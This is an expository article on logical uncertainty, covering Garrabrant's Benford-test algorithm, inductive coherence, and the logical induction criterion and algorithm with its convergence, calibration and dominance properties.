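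Suppose g and h are hard yes-or-no calculations, and each appears to give yes independently with probability 1/3. A program must first answer whether exactly one of them gives yes. If it can't yet compute either, it should say yes with probability 4/9. Later, when it has had time to compute g but not h, it must answer whether h gives yes. It can choose the answer that would make its early guess correct. It then gets both questions right whenever the early guess was right, while a program that makes a fresh guess about h has to guess correctly twice. Programs that reuse their early guess come to dominate, and they say yes to h with probability 4/9 or 5/9, depending on g, even though the right probability is still 1/3.

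### The algorithm that passes

In March 2015, Garrabrant found an algorithm that passes the test, though he later called it "really hacky and ugly". It looks for a reference class, a set of similar sentences whose record is a good guide to the new sentence.

For the Nth sentence, the candidate probabilities are 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. The candidate classes are given by all programs shorter than log N bits that accept the Nth sentence within time T(N). The algorithm takes each candidate probability P with each pair of programs X and Y, and does the following:

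1. It goes through the first N sentences in order and picks out those that both X and Y accept within the time limit for each sentence.
2. It searches for a proof or refutation of each one for time T(N), and stops at the first sentence that the search doesn't settle.
3. It counts the settled sentences, Q, and finds the fraction of them that are theorems, F. The pair's score is the length of X in bits or

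|F − P| × √Q / (length of Y × √(log log Q)),

whichever is larger.

For each P and Y, the algorithm finds the lowest score over all X. For each P, it then takes the highest of these scores over all Y, and it outputs the P whose highest score is lowest.

In effect, Y is an objection to P, and X is a reply. In the earlier version of the test, a probability of 0.3 for the sentence that the 1,000th term starts with 1 fits the record of the whole sequence. But if Y selects only terms whose position is a power of 10, all the settled sentences are true whatever X is, so 0.3 gets a bad score once there are enough of them. With a probability of 1, even if Y selects the whole sequence, X can select the terms at those positions, so the sentences in both classes are all true and 1 does better than 0.3.

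Stopping at the first unsettled sentence prevents a bias. If true sentences in a class tend to have shorter proofs than false ones have refutations, the sentences settled so far will include too many true ones. But if a class contains an undecidable sentence, no sentence after it is ever counted.

### What the theorem assumes and guarantees

By the theorem, the algorithm's outputs converge to p on any irreducible pattern with probability p. In the two-part proof, let Z be a program that recognises the pattern.

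- Some candidate always has a good score. If P is the nearest candidate below p, then X = Z is an adequate reply to every Y, because the third condition limits how far the frequency in any part of the pattern can stray from p. The score stays below some constant C, however large N is.
- No candidate far from p keeps a score below C. Take Y = Z. Only finitely many programs X have fewer than C bits, and for each one that still matters, the number of settled sentences it shares with Z grows without limit. Their frequency approaches p, so the score of a P that differs from p by a fixed amount eventually exceeds C.

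Applying this to the sentences Bₙ requires assuming that they are an irreducible pattern. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* points out, in the post on irreducible patterns, that the definition only needs to be a necessary condition for looking random. If it also admits some sequences that don't look very random, the theorem covers more cases.

The algorithm also gets more time than the programs that define the pattern. It may run about N⁴ simulations, so its total time is on the order of T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N). This is small compared with the time needed to calculate the Benford digits, but it means the theorem doesn't cover patterns defined by programs as slow as the algorithm itself.

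The main weakness is slow convergence. Suppose a 20-bit program is the only one that accepts the Nth sentence, and 30% of the settled sentences in its class are true. With 100 million settled sentences, every candidate from about 0.23 to 0.37 has the same score. The published code tries candidates in increasing order and keeps the first one that ties, so it outputs 0.23. With 10 billion settled sentences, it outputs 0.29. For the Benford sequence itself, a real computer can settle only two sentences, and both are false because 27 starts with 2 and 7,625,597,484,987 starts with 7. People instead get 0.301 from the proved frequencies of first digits among all powers of 3.

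### Two kinds of convergence

Passing the Benford test is separate from having a coherent limit, because the two involve different limits. A coherent limit concerns the probability that each fixed sentence receives as computing time grows, while the Benford test concerns the probabilities along a sequence of sentences, each still too hard to decide in the time allowed for it.

A program can approximate a coherent prior, as the programs for random theories do, and still fail the test, because it may give a sentence any probability until it finds a proof or refutation. Suppose it assigns each Bₙ a probability of 0.9 until then, and 30.1% of the sentences are true. Its average Brier loss before the calculations finish is about 0.57, compared with 0.21 for a program that assigns each one 0.301.

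The Benford algorithm gives each sentence only one probability, so *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* studies convergence on a sentence A by putting pairs of negations in front of it. The sentences A, not-not-A, not-not-not-not-A and so on are all equivalent, but the algorithm has more time for each because they come later and later in the numbering. If A is provable, they form an irreducible pattern with probability 1, and the outputs converge to 1. If A is refutable, the outputs converge to 0. If A is undecidable, the sentences don't form an irreducible pattern, so the theorem about such patterns doesn't apply. The outputs might never converge, and even if they did, the limits for different undecidable sentences might not obey the probability axioms. The conference version of the paper calls the lack of such properties the main drawback of the approach.

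### Inductive coherence

As a step towards combining the two achievements, Garrabrant defined uniform coherence in July 2015. *Inductive Coherence* presents the finished version under a new name. Let Mₙ(A) be the probability that a program gives A at stage n. A sequence of sentences is quickly computable if a program can write out the nth one in time polynomial in n. The program M is inductively coherent with respect to PA if:

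1. Mₙ(0 = 1) approaches 0.
2. Mₙ(Aₙ) converges whenever the sequence Aₙ is quickly computable and PA proves that each sentence implies the next.
3. Mₙ(Aₙ) + Mₙ(Bₙ) + Mₙ(Cₙ) approaches 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and PA proves, for each n, that exactly one of the three sentences is true.

The third condition implies that if Aₙ and Dₙ are equivalent, their probabilities approach each other, even if the shortest proofs of their equivalence grow faster than exponentially. This follows from applying the condition first to Aₙ, not-Aₙ and 0 = 1, then to Dₙ, not-Aₙ and 0 = 1, and subtracting one sum from the other.

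Another consequence is that if at most one of the sentences A₁, A₂, ... can be true, the probability of Aₙ approaches 0 as n grows. Let Eₙ be "A₁ or A₂ or ... or Aₙ". Each Eₙ implies the next, so by the second condition their probabilities converge to some number q. Exactly one of Eₙ₋₁, Aₙ and not-Eₙ is true. The probability of Eₙ₋₁ approaches q and that of not-Eₙ approaches 1 − q, so the probability of Aₙ must approach 0.

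Inductive coherence also guarantees a coherent limit. A program can output the same sentence repeatedly, so every constant sequence is quickly computable. The second condition then ensures that the probability of every sentence, including undecidable ones, converges, and the other conditions make the limits coherent.

At stage n, the approximation to the modified Demski prior that meets these conditions runs 2ⁿ random programs for 2ⁿ steps each. It adds a program's claims to the theory if they pass a consistency check. The check rejects a set of sentences if it finds a short proof of a contradiction, or if it can rule out both a short sentence and its negation. The second test prevents the kind of problem Appel found in his own prior, where neither s nor not-s could come next.

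The word "quickly" applies only to writing out the sentences. Inductive coherence limits how many stages a program needs but not how long each stage takes, which may be exponential time or worse.

It has no way to learn frequencies, since it fixes only the sum of the probabilities of the possible digits. *Inductive Coherence* describes what is missing in terms of accuracy. Suppose a sequence of calculations gives 1 a tenth of the time, and no polynomial-time program has a lower average squared error than one that always answers 0.1. A good reasoner's probabilities should then approach 0.1 until it can do the calculations, but the three conditions don't require this.

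### Learning frequencies when the answers come late

In a companion paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) study a reasoner that chooses among forecasters and must wait longer and longer to learn which was right. They show that total loss can be a misleading guide in this setting.

Suppose forecasters have to predict a fair coin flip once before seeing the result, a second flip 10 times, a third 100 times, and so on. A forecaster who always gives heads a probability of 0.5 has the lowest expected loss, with a total Brier loss of 27.75 after the first three flips. A forecaster who always gives heads a probability of 1 has a total loss of at most 11 if the third flip lands heads, and at least 100 if it lands tails. The latest flip always accounts for most of the predictions, so the ranking of the two forecasters keeps reversing.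 One remedy is to compare them only on a subset of predictions, each made after the result of the previous one was known, so that each flip counts at most once.

With this method, the reasoner's predictions converge to the best possible ones on any subsequence where some available forecaster already predicts that well. But the theorem is about random sequences rather than calculations, and Garrabrant and colleagues knew of no satisfactory definition of randomness for a reasoner with limited resources that would let them extend it to calculations. They describe their bounds on the speed of convergence as very weak. They also see no reason to expect the probabilities to be coherent, so the probabilities of a sentence and its negation might not add up to 1.

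MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* presents the two papers as solving separate halves of the problem, and reports that the methods for one half don't seem to help with the other. Garrabrant had already noticed a connection between the halves in February 2016. If probabilities fail the Benford test, or have no coherent limit, some gambler with limited starting wealth can make unlimited profits by betting against them. Both the coherent limit and the right frequencies therefore follow from the condition on betting strategies in *Logical Induction*.

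## Logical induction: the criterion and the algorithm

*Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, describes a reasoner who writes down a new list of probabilities every day, rather than starting with a single prior and changing it only by conditioning. The reasoner treats each probability as a price. If a sentence has probability 0.6 on day n, anyone may buy or sell a share in it for 60 cents that day. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The one condition on the prices is that no quickly computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk.

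### The parts of the criterion

The reasoner learns theorems from a deductive process, a program that releases a finite set of sentences each day and never withdraws any. In the paper's standard example, the sentences released by day n are the theorems of PA provable in at most n characters. They include the logical axioms for "every" and "some", because the rest of the framework uses only truth tables.

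The prices on each day are fractions between 0 and 1 that a program can calculate. They don't have to obey the probability axioms.

A trader is a program that writes an order for each day. The order lists sentences and gives a formula for how many shares of each to buy, where a negative number means a sale. The formula can use the prices of any sentences on any day up to and including the current one. It combines these prices and rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and dividing 1 by a number that is at least 1. These formulas are continuous, so a small enough change in the prices makes only a small change in the number of shares. The trader is efficiently computable if it writes the order for day n in time polynomial in n.

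A trader's holdings are its cash, which may be negative, plus its shares. The value of these holdings depends on which sentences are true. On most days the reasoner doesn't know this, so the criterion assigns them a separate value in every world that is propositionally consistent with the theorems released so far.

A trader exploits the prices if these values, across all days and all the worlds admitted on each day, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. The large gains only have to be possible in some admitted world. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

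A simpler rule would pay out on a share only when the deductive process releases its sentence. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, point out that this would create a market in whether sentences are provable, and shares in unprovable sentences would be worthless. Valuing holdings across worlds avoids this. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. Once the process releases "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every admitted world. The trader paid $5, so it is at least $5 ahead, even though neither share would ever pay out under the simpler rule.

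### One trader at work

Suppose a sentence S and its negation both have a price of 0.6. A trader who sells one share of each receives $1.20. In every propositionally consistent world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the trader owes $1 and is certain to gain 20 cents.

The trader can do this with a continuous order by selling 5 × max(0, P(S) + P(not-S) − 1) shares of each. At prices of 0.6 and 0.6, it sells one share of each. If the prices stay there, it gains 20 cents a day in every world, with no risk of loss. Its total gains grow without limit, so it exploits the market, and a logical inductor can't keep prices at these levels forever.

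The inductor can still make this mistake for any finite number of days. If both prices are 0.6 for 50 days and add up to 1 from then on, the trader makes $10 and then nothing more, which does not count as exploitation.

A trader can still exploit a mistake that shrinks each day if it shrinks slowly. Suppose the two prices add up to 1 + 1/n on day n. A trader that sells n² shares of each for every dollar of excess will sell n shares of each on day n and gain $1 every day.

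A trader can also exploit prices while taking some risk, as long as the risk is limited. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" has a price of $0.50 every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the process releases the theorem on day 20. Until then, truth tables allow worlds in which the sentence is false, and by day 19 the trader is $9.50 down in those worlds. On day 20 those worlds are ruled out. The trader is then $10 ahead in every remaining world and gains 50 cents a day from then on.

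Garrabrant and colleagues describe the criterion as a weakening of the classical Dutch book requirement. Under the classical requirement, someone who knew the 10^100th digit of π could take money from anyone who priced a 7 at one in ten. The new criterion allows this because the gain from a single bet is limited. It also limits the bookmaker to polynomial time, although Garrabrant and colleagues say that this particular limit isn't essential to the definition and that a tighter one, such as n², would give a less capable inductor that runs faster.

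### Why orders must be continuous

A trader's order depends on the day's prices, and the algorithm has to choose prices at which the trader can gain almost nothing. A sentence about its own price shows that such prices may not exist. Let X be the sentence "the price of X today is below 0.5", which the language of PA can express by self-reference. Suppose a trader buys one share of X if the price is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise. The trader profits at every price, because X is true whenever it buys and false whenever it sells.

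A continuous trader can't switch from buying to selling as the price rises without passing through a price at which it does neither. For example, it could buy one share at any price up to 0.49, sell one at any price from 0.51 up, and change its order linearly in between, so that it trades nothing at 0.5. In effect, continuity means traders can see prices only to limited precision.

### Prices that leave one trader nothing to gain

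The main theorem is that for every deductive process, some program computes a logical inductor. By contrast, no program can compute a prior that is coherent with PA.

The construction starts with a single trader whose order for the day is a fixed function of the prices and involves finitely many sentences. Given any list of prices for those sentences, the construction adds to each price the number of shares of that sentence the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell. It then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0.

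This adjustment turns one list of prices into another, and it is continuous because the order is. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some list stays the same under the adjustment. For each sentence on that list, there are three possibilities:

- The trader doesn't trade in the sentence.
- It buys shares, but the price is already 1.
- It sells shares, but the price is already 0.

A trader cannot profit by paying $1 for a share that pays at most $1, or by giving a share away. The whole order therefore makes no profit in any world.

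Repeating the adjustment doesn't always lead to such a list. Suppose a trader sells one share each of S and not-S for every dollar by which the sum of their prices exceeds 1, and buys at the same rate when the sum is below 1. Prices of 0.6 and 0.6 then become 0.4 and 0.4, and the next adjustment returns them to 0.6 and 0.6, although prices of 0.5 and 0.5 would stay the same.

The algorithm therefore searches by brute force. On day n, it tries finite lists of fractions between 0 and 1 until it finds one at which the order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever of its sentences are true. The prices that Brouwer's theorem guarantees may be irrational, but by continuity some fractions close to them meet this limit. The trader's total gain is then less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., or $1, so it can't exploit these prices.

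### Combining all the traders

To defeat every efficient trader at once, the algorithm combines them into one.

1. It lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs each program for the number of steps that its polynomial allows, and if the program hasn't written a valid order by then, it trades nothing that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. If an order could lose more than a copy has left in some admitted world, the algorithm scales the order down. For example, if the copy has 40 cents left in a world where the order would lose 80 cents, the algorithm halves the order. A copy whose budget has run out in some admitted world stops trading for good.
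3. It multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds up all the results. Trader k starts on day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any day. Copies with large enough budgets all place the same order, so the algorithm can add them up in one step.

The result is a single continuous order. On day n, the algorithm computes this order and then finds prices at which the order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars.

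The search for prices considers every combination of truth values, including contradictory ones, so it doesn't use the theorems. Theorems affect the prices only by changing what traders can afford. If "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 0.5, the copies of its buyer with budgets of up to $9 would run out of money before day 20. The copies with $10 or more would still be trading when the theorem ruled out the worlds in which they had lost money.

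### Why no trader exploits the result

Suppose trader k exploits the prices. Starting late changes its total by only a fixed amount. Its possible losses are limited, so some budget b is large enough that it never restricts the trader, and the copy with that budget also exploits the prices.

The combined trader holds this copy with weight w = 2^(−k−b). The other copies can't lose more than their budgets, and their weighted budgets add up to less than $2. So if the copy is worth V in some admitted world, the combined trader is worth more than wV − 2 in that world. But the algorithm keeps the combined trader's total gain below $1 in every world, so wV − 2 < 1, and V < 3/w. The copy's gains therefore have an upper limit, which contradicts the assumption that it exploits the prices.

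This also gives a rough limit on how long a mistake can last. The trader that sells S and not-S never risks anything, so a budget of $1 is enough. If it is tenth on the list, its weight is 2⁻¹¹ and its total gain always stays below $6,144. It gains 20 cents on each day that both prices are 0.6, so there can be fewer than 30,720 such days after it starts trading.

Most traders come much later on the list. If the list puts shorter programs first, a trader with a 100-bit program could be near position 2^100, and its weight would be about 2^(−2^100). The proof still works, but the limit on that trader's gains is too high to matter in practice.

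### Traders in place of hypotheses

The algorithm resembles a Bayesian mixture, with traders in place of priors. *Logical Induction* compares it to Solomonoff's method of prediction and lists the use of traders as one of the key differences.

| | Bayesian mixture | Logical induction algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Component | A prior | A trader with a budget |
| What a component supplies | A probability for every list of answers | Orders for whichever sentences it chooses |
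| Effect of its record | Conditioning changes its weight | Gains and losses change how much it can stake |
| Guarantee for a component of weight w | The mixture's total log loss exceeds the component's by at most log(1/w) | The component gains less than 3/w dollars |

A trader can specialise in correcting one kind of mistake, whereas each component of a mixture has to predict everything. The trader that sells S and not-S, for example, doesn't have to estimate whether S is true or even interpret S. The difference matters in arithmetic because no program can separate PA's theorems from its refutable sentences, so no component of a mixture of programs could get them all right.

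The algorithm starts with no information about arithmetic. The deductive process supplies only facts about which sentences are true or false, alone or in combination, where the basic sentences are those that truth tables treat as units. If these units are numbered, the facts have forms such as "number 8,517 is false" and "either number 92,305 or number 19,666 is true". Any connection between the general sentence "every x has F" and its instances has to come from such facts.

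Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh count this as a serious limitation. They object that the framework ignores the structure of "every" and "some", and so doesn't relate the probability of "some x has F" to the probabilities of its instances as probability theory would. The objection is only partly right, because PA proves that F(3) implies "some x has F", so in the limit the general sentence is at least as probable as F(3). But the framework doesn't meet the Gaifman condition, and no limit-computable prior coherent with PA can.

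Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different market that uses the structure of a sentence directly. The owner of a share in "some x has F" can exchange it for a share in any finite disjunction of instances. But they acknowledge that traders no longer have an incentive to move the price to their own probability for the sentence.

### Running time

*Logical Induction* gives no formula for the algorithm's running time, which it calls "underspecified" because the time depends heavily on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions. Elsewhere it calls the running time "abysmal". Besides searching for prices, the algorithm has to apply the budgets by checking which combinations of truth values are consistent with the released theorems, and this check can take exponential time.

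No logical inductor over PA has a computable bound on how fast its prices converge. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence A and any margin, a day after which the price of A stays within that margin of 1 if A is a theorem. We could then decide whether PA proves A by running two searches at once, one for a proof of A and the other for a margin and a day after the computed one on which the price is further than that margin from 1. The first search succeeds if A is a theorem, and the second succeeds if it isn't, because an inductor's price for an unprovable sentence converges to something below 1. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA, so no such bound exists.

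The algorithm isn't intended for practical use. "Logical Induction" presents it in the hope that it will serve as a theoretical model, as Solomonoff's uncomputable method has. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses it this way to describe how a program with limited computing power could, before finding a proof either way, become more or less confident that another program will cooperate with it.

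### Where a prior remains

The criterion doesn't include a prior, but anyone who builds an inductor still has to make choices that act like one, such as which theory to use. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that the framework assumes the deductive process is trustworthy and gives no reason why a reasoner should believe PA.

The order and weights of the traders also matter. Suppose only two traders trade the sentence "PA is consistent", and they start on day 20. At price p, one buys 0.9 − p shares and the other buys 0.5 − p, so each sells when the price is above its target. If the trader with the 0.9 target is first on the list and the other is second, their total weights are 1/2 and 1/4, and their combined order is zero at a price of about 0.77. If they swap places, that price is about 0.63. The price is a weighted average of the two targets, and the traders' weights act as prior probabilities.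 PA can't settle this sentence, so no proof will override the traders' influence.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's version of the algorithm lets each trader start with any amount of money, as long as the total is finite. The starting amounts could therefore favour traders with short programs much less steeply than the original paper's weights do.

On early days, even the order in which the program tries prices can matter. If the same two traders start on day 2, with the target of 0.9 first, the algorithm accepts any price at which they could gain at most 25 cents together. They could gain 57.5 cents at a price of 0 but only 17.5 cents at a price of 1. A program that tries 0 and 1 before other fractions would therefore set the price at 1, and the reasoner would be certain, for no good reason, that PA is consistent.

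The criterion permits such prices. *Logical Induction* proves that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, even if every price on day 23 becomes 0. The reason is simple when each day's list of prices is finite, as it is in the algorithm. If a trader exploited the altered prices, another trader could store those prices in its program, make no trades on the altered days, and copy the first trader's orders on all other days. Its total would differ from the first trader's by only a limited amount, so it would exploit the original prices, which is impossible.

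A logical inductor can therefore give the sentence "the 10^100th digit of π is 7" a probability of 0.9 every day for its first billion days.

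## How accurate logical inductors are, and which priors they dominate

A logical inductor can have any prices for its first billion days, so its guarantees concern only the long run. Their proofs follow a common pattern. If the prices kept failing in a way that an efficient program could detect, a trader could repeatedly profit from the failure while risking only a fixed amount, and the criterion rules out such traders. The inductor below works over PA, so its deductive process eventually releases every theorem of PA.

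### Convergence and coherence in the limit

Suppose the price of a sentence is below 0.4 on infinitely many days and above 0.6 on infinitely many others. A trader could repeatedly buy one share when the price is low and sell it when the price is high, gaining at least 20 cents per round. Traders can't exploit a logical inductor this way, so the price of every sentence converges. *Logical Induction* also requires the trader to phase in its orders gradually around the two thresholds, because orders must be continuous, and never to hold more than one share. If it bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 in successive rounds, it would profit from each round, but its possible losses would have no limit.

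The theorem holds for any deductive process, including one run by a troll that looks at each day's prices before choosing the next theorem. The troll and the inductor together are still a program, and the trader would make money from any endless swings the troll caused. A computable prior that conditions on the same theorems has no such protection.

The limiting prices, P∞, are coherent with respect to PA. If a theorem's price converged to 0.9, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day at a profit of about 10 cents. Or suppose PA proves that A and B are not both true, but P∞(A or B) is less than P∞(A) + P∞(B). A trader could then repeatedly buy "A or B" and sell A and B separately. Once the process has released the proof, the payoffs of these shares cancel out in every admitted world, and the trader keeps the difference in price.

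Demski's priors already had coherent limits. What logical induction adds is a set of guarantees about prices before the proofs arrive.

### Timely belief

Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA cannot prove this general fact. PA can still prove the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" for each n, because it can prove the result of running the program on that input. The proof may be far too long for the deductive process to release by day n.

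By the theorem on timely belief, if an efficient program can write out a list of theorems, the probability a logical inductor assigns to the nth one on day n approaches 1. If the list instead consists of sentences that PA refutes, the probability approaches 0.

If the price fell below 0.9 infinitely often, a trader could buy one share below 0.9, wait for the deductive process to confirm the sentence, and then look for another share below 0.9. It would gain at least 10 cents each time and never hold more than one unconfirmed share. The same argument works for any threshold below 1.

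Because this trader waits for a proof after buying a share, its profits also don't limit how long prices can take to converge. If it buys on day 50 and the proof arrives on day 10^50, it doesn't act on any other low prices in between. *Logical Induction* mentions that cleverer traders could exploit the prices faster, but no inductor over PA has a computable bound on its speed of convergence.

The inductor also learns relations between sentences. Suppose an efficient program lists groups of seven sentences, and PA proves that exactly three in each group are true. For large n, the day-n prices of the nth group add up to nearly 3, even if nobody can tell which three are true. Similarly, the prices of the ten possible values of a remote digit of π come to add up to 1. A logical inductor is therefore inductively coherent, but the properties described so far don't determine how it divides the total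 among the ten values.

### Calibration and bias

A reasoner is well calibrated if about 80% of the sentences to which it gives probability 0.8 are true. Take an efficiently written list of sentences that PA decides, and select the nth sentence if its price on day n is between 0.79 and 0.81. Suppose this selects infinitely many sentences. If the proportion of theorems among them converges, it converges to a value in that range. Otherwise, it still comes arbitrarily close to the range infinitely often. (The exact theorem gives sentences near the edges of the range partial weight.)

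Calibration alone is easy to fake, since a reasoner can price some obvious truths at 0.8 to raise the fraction of true sentences at that price. The recurring unbiasedness theorem therefore covers any selection rule that a trader could compute from the prices. The rule gives each sentence a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must sum to infinity. If the weighted average of price minus truth value converges, it converges to 0. Otherwise, it comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often.

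To see why, suppose that the average error eventually stayed above 0.1. A trader could sell the same small fraction of a share in each selected sentence, over a stretch so long that earlier sentences hardly affect the average. Prices within the stretch would then be too high by nearly 0.1 on average. If the fractions add up to one share, the trader gains nearly 10 cents once the process settles all the sentences, and can then start on a longer stretch.

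The word "recurring" matters when the answers come in blocks. Suppose each block repeats the question of whether a different unpredictable digit of π is even, and each is ten times as long as the block before, as with the repeated predictions of coin flips. A price of 0.5 is sensible throughout, but the proportion of true sentences keeps swinging between above 90% and below 10%, so the average error repeatedly passes through 0 without settling there.

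A second theorem guarantees that the average error converges to 0 if feedback is prompt, meaning that the selected sentences are spaced out enough for a program to work out each answer in time for the next one. The argument is simplest when the deductive process itself has released the answer by then. If prices tend to be too high, a trader that starts with $1 can sell 0.05 shares of each selected sentence for every dollar it has at the time. It can't go bankrupt, because each bet risks at most 5% of its wealth. If prices are too high by an average of 0.1 over the first 10,000 selected sentences, its $1 grows to at least $70 billion. The strategy needs prompt answers because the size of each bet depends on how the earlier bets turned out.

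### Learned frequencies

An efficient program can write out the sentences "digit number N of π is 7", where N in the nth sentence is a tower of n tens, each the exponent of the one below. Apparently no efficient program can calculate the digits in time. *Logical Induction* calls a list of sentences, each of which PA proves or disproves, pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of theorems among the selected sentences converges to p under every selection rule of the kind just described. For such a list, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p.

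Suppose p is 0.1 but the price is below 0.05 infinitely often. A trader could buy at those prices while holding at most one unsettled share in total. Its purchases form a selection rule, so about a tenth of its shares pay $1. The trader therefore spends less than 5 cents per share on shares worth about 10 cents each on average.

An inductor therefore learns to give each distant digit of π a one in ten chance of being 7, provided that no efficient rule can pick out digits that are 7 either more often or less often than that. It passes the Benford test on a similar assumption. Nobody has proved either assumption, and whether each holds depends on the inductor, because the selection rules may use the inductor's own probabilities.

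Timely belief is a special case, because in a list of theorems the frequency is 1 under every selection rule. A stronger version of the theorem, for answers that come in blocks, uses only selection rules that put a limited total weight on any period in which answers may still be pending. If the frequency is one half under all of these rules, the price in the example with repeated questions approaches 0.5.

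### The limit as a prior over complete theories

All these guarantees concern a sentence's price on the day it comes up. P∞ is no use for digits of π, since it gives each sentence about a digit probability 0 or 1. But it is a probability distribution over the complete, consistent extensions of PA, so it can serve as a prior over sentences that PA leaves undecided.

P∞ gives such sentences probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, a property called non-dogmatism. If PA doesn't refute A but the price of A converged to 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, a third for at most 12.5 cents, and so on, spending at most $1 in total. Some admitted world always makes A true, so the shares' possible value would have no upper limit. Similarly, a trader could exploit the market by selling shares if the price of an unprovable sentence converged to 1.

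For example, P∞ assigns "PA is consistent" a probability below 1, leaving some probability for worlds in which a nonstandard number codes a proof of a contradiction. Yet for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to "no proof of 0 = 1 from PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n increases.

Non-dogmatism extends to infinite lists of axioms. P∞ gives positive joint probability to any list that a program can write out, as long as the list is consistent with PA. Otherwise, a trader could buy the conjunction of the first n axioms for larger and larger n, as its price fell below one half, one quarter and so on. For example, suppose the language has a symbol for set membership that PA does not constrain. The axioms of set theory, if they are consistent with PA, then have a positive probability of all being true together. That probability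 would be zero if P∞ treated each axiom as an independent fair coin toss.

The probability can be very low for complicated sentences. If the shortest program that prints A has k bits, and PA doesn't refute A, then P∞(A) is at least C × 2⁻ᵏ, where C is a positive constant that depends on the inductor but not on A. The proof idea is that a trader can set aside 2⁻ᵏ dollars for each sentence with a k-bit program. With a suitable coding of programs, these amounts add up to at most $1. If there were no such C, some sentence would eventually be so cheap that its share of the money could buy a thousand shares, another could buy a million, and so on without limit. (No program can compute k, but a trader can use estimates that improve over time.)

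### Dominating the universal semimeasure

Suppose we add to the language symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on that PA's axioms don't mention, and use them to represent a sequence of observations. Let P∞(x) be the probability that the first observations match a string x, and let M be Solomonoff's universal semimeasure. *Logical Induction* proves that there is a positive constant C such that P∞(x) > C × M(x) for every x. P∞ therefore multiplicatively dominates M, and hence every computable prior over sequences.

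The dominance is strict because M does not dominate P∞, for the same reason as with the modified Demski prior. The statements "bₙ is true if and only if the nth sentence of arithmetic is true" are consistent and a program can list them, so P∞ gives them positive joint probability. But M gives zero weight to the sequences that describe complete, consistent extensions of PA, as does every computable prior.

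This result holds only for the limit of the inductor's prices, which no program can compute. On any given day, the algorithm gives nonzero prices to only finitely many sentences, so that day's prices can't dominate a prior of this kind.

Dominance does not guarantee that M becomes nearly certain of every bit that follows a simple rule. Suppose every second bit of a sequence copies the bit before it, while an adversary chooses the other bits. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) recounts a construction by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane in which the adversary bases its choices on M's own predictions. On infinitely many of the copied bits, M then gives the correct value a probability at least a fixed amount below 1.

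*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) proves bounds on how fast M learns such patterns when its probabilities for the next bit are rescaled to add up to 1. P∞ is already a probability distribution, so it needs no rescaling. But these bounds are for Solomonoff's method, not logical inductors, and dominance alone doesn't show that P∞ learns the copied bits.

### Conditioning an inductor

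A reasoner with a logical inductor can update on a sentence either by conditioning the day's prices on it, or by letting the deductive process output it and waiting for the prices to adjust.

Early prices can imply conditional probabilities above 1. If "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 1 cent, dividing the prices gives 12, so the definition caps the probability of A given B at 1. Even so, *Logical Induction* proves that conditioning each day's prices on B gives a logical inductor over PA plus B. One can also condition on the first n sentences of a list on day n, if the list can be generated efficiently. Doing this with the axioms of PA turns an inductor that starts with no theory into one over PA.

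This is because traders can make conditional bets in the original market. Suppose "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 40 cents, so the price of A conditional on B is 30 cents. A trader who buys one share of "A and B" and sells 0.3 shares of B pays nothing overall. If B is false, both positions are worthless, so the trader neither gains nor loses. If B is true, the trader gains 70 cents when A is true and loses 30 cents when A is false, as if it had bought A for 30 cents. So if a trader could exploit the conditional prices, another could exploit the original ones.

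In the inductor's daily revisions, by contrast, a new theorem affects prices only through the traders' budgets, and the algorithm never divides one price by another. Prices can also move on a day with no relevant theorem because a new trader has started trading.

PA can express sentences about the inductor's own later prices, so the inductor has expectations about them. For sentences on an efficiently written list, the price on day n comes to match the inductor's expectation of the price on a chosen later day, so the revisions still satisfy a condition that conditioning satisfies. Roughly, the inductor also trusts its later prices. Given that its later price for a sentence will be above 0.95, it gives the sentence a probability of at least about 0.95 now. (The exact theorem blurs the threshold, because a sentence about its own future price could be a counterexample to a version with a sharp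 one.) This property is close to the trust between present and future selves that Demski had found to be enough for a reasoner to approve of its future plans.

### Demski's case against always conditioning

Demski defends revision of this kind in his 2020 essay *Radical Probabilism*, named after a view of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who argued that experience can change people's probabilities without making them certain of anything. In his best-known example, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and comes to think it is probably green. They cannot state any sentence that the glimpse made certain, so they have nothing to condition on.

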